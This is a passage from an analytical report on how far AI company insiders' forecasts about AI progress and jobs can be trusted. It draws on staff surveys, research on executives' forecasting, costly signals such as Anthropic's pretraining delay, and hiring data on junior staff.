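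Self-selection could account for the rest without being very extreme, since someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to apply to an AI company. For selection alone to raise the share from 39 percent to 91, people who expect such a discovery would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up in the staff sample as people who don't. But that ratio is based on all adults, most of whom were never going to work at an AI company. If 70 percent of the people with the right skills and interests already expected a discovery, those who did would need to be only about four times as likely to join and respond.

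Anthropic's staff do have relevant experience. Fifty-nine percent of them said that AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use AI at work. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and disagreed about how fast it would improve. Either knowledge of internal trends or optimism among the staff could explain that disagreement.

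Events so far have supported the staff's prediction more than the public's. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public figure had risen to 44 percent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is arguably a discovery of Nobel standing, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. If it counts, the staff were right with more than three years to spare. This doesn't show why they were right, because people who joined out of enthusiasm would have given the same answer as people who had seen the evidence.

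Anthropic could learn more by asking people for their forecasts when they accept a job and again a year later. If their forecasts rose much more than those of similar people who went elsewhere, experience at the company would be changing their minds. The poll covered every department, so Anthropic could also compare the forecasts of employees who work with unreleased models with those of employees who don't.

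The gap widens when economists turn these beliefs into growth rates. Park reports that Anthropic's economic model converts the median employee's answers into American growth of 17.1 percent in 2030 and the median adult's into 5.4 percent. When Karger and colleagues asked AI company employees directly for a growth forecast, the median was 2.5 percent, so knowing what AI will be able to do evidently isn't enough to predict its effect on the economy.

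Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes AI insiders and economists who remained far apart even when they had a financial incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they differ in their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. In Bayes' formula, those starting beliefs would be the priors, and two people with different priors can reach very different conclusions even if they accept the same evidence and give it the same weight.

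### How well executives forecast

Researchers have studied executives outside AI much more. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey used ten years of surveys in which American finance chiefs predicted the stock market's return over the next year. Each gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 10 percent chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. If these estimates were accurate, the actual return would have landed between the two figures about 80 percent of the time. It did so in 36 percent of the more than 13,300 forecasts.

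If returns follow a bell curve and the forecasts were centred correctly, the ranges should have been about 2.7 times as wide. Widening the three-to-six-month range in Amodei's coding forecast by the same factor gives roughly zero to nine months, which is still too short even for Anthropic. Amodei didn't offer his range as an 80 percent interval, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests he was too optimistic as well as too precise.

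Ben-David and colleagues found that the finance chiefs who were most overconfident about the stock market tended to be overconfident about their own firms' prospects too, even though one might expect them to know their own firms better than the market.

Inside knowledge helps with some questions. Amy Hutton, Lian Fen Lee and Susan Shu compared managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings with those of outside analysts in *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (2012). Managers were more accurate only about half the time. They did better when earnings depended on their own decisions, and analysts did better when earnings depended on the wider economy. AI leaders have also done best when predicting what their own companies would build.

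Incentives also distort predictions more when exaggeration is hard to detect. Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken found in *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (2005) that managers slanted their earnings forecasts to suit their own interests mainly when investors would have had trouble detecting the bias. Anyone can check an earnings forecast within months, when the company reports its results. A prediction of "AGI within a few years" has no agreed test and a distant deadline, so it leaves far more room for exaggeration.

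### Signals that cost something

A statement is more informative if the speaker would face a serious penalty for making it falsely. False statements in interviews carry almost no penalty. American investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, and the legal protection that covers many companies' forecasts doesn't extend to an initial public offering. Anthropic gave its latest figure for Claude's share of the company's code in its prospectus, so the figure is more credible than it would be in a podcast, but it is just as vague.

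A warning in a company's prospectus that AI may disrupt employment would be weak evidence that the company's leaders expect it to. Lawyers advise companies to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over the ones left out.

A company's spending on computing power reveals less about its leader's beliefs than the size of the spending suggests. According to a post that Marcus reproduces, OpenAI has agreed to buy $750 billion of computing through 2030. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $100 billion on data centres that will earn it $1 trillion if AI automates most office work and $60 billion if it doesn't. The investment breaks even on average if the chance of automation is only about 4 percent. A leader who thinks the chance is 10 percent and one who thinks it is 90 percent would both build the data centres, and both might say in public that automation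 was coming. Altman has said he worries about the world's plans for building computing capacity, though not about OpenAI's.

Anthropic's delay looks like a better signal, because the company gave something up. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the announcement, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei writes that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's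 post wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in September. If its next model would raise that by a fifth, delaying the model by six weeks would postpone about $1.5 billion of revenue.

But the delay also benefited the company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic had been losing allies in the AI safety movement, and a visible sacrifice might win some of them back. Nolan was already calling Anthropic a $1 trillion public company two days before the announcement, so the announcement couldn't lower the price of the initial offering. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project called the essay a step in the right direction but not far enough, and estimated that the delay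 would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The delay is good evidence that Amodei believes powerful models will arrive soon, but much weaker evidence that he is right. It is weaker still as evidence about jobs, because a model that is dangerous because it can find flaws in banking software may still be unable to replace the bank's staff.

A company's own hiring is a more relevant signal for employment. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of the positions Anthropic hires for, as one would expect if its managers believed Amodei's warning about entry-level work. If they acted on that belief and were wrong, the company would train too few beginners and later run short of experienced people. But a smaller share needn't mean fewer jobs. If a company hires 30 juniors among 100 new employees one year and 80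 among 400 the next, their share falls from 30 percent to 20 while their number more than doubles. The ministry should ask AI companies for both the number and the share of juniors they hire, and ask the companies that buy their products for the same figures.
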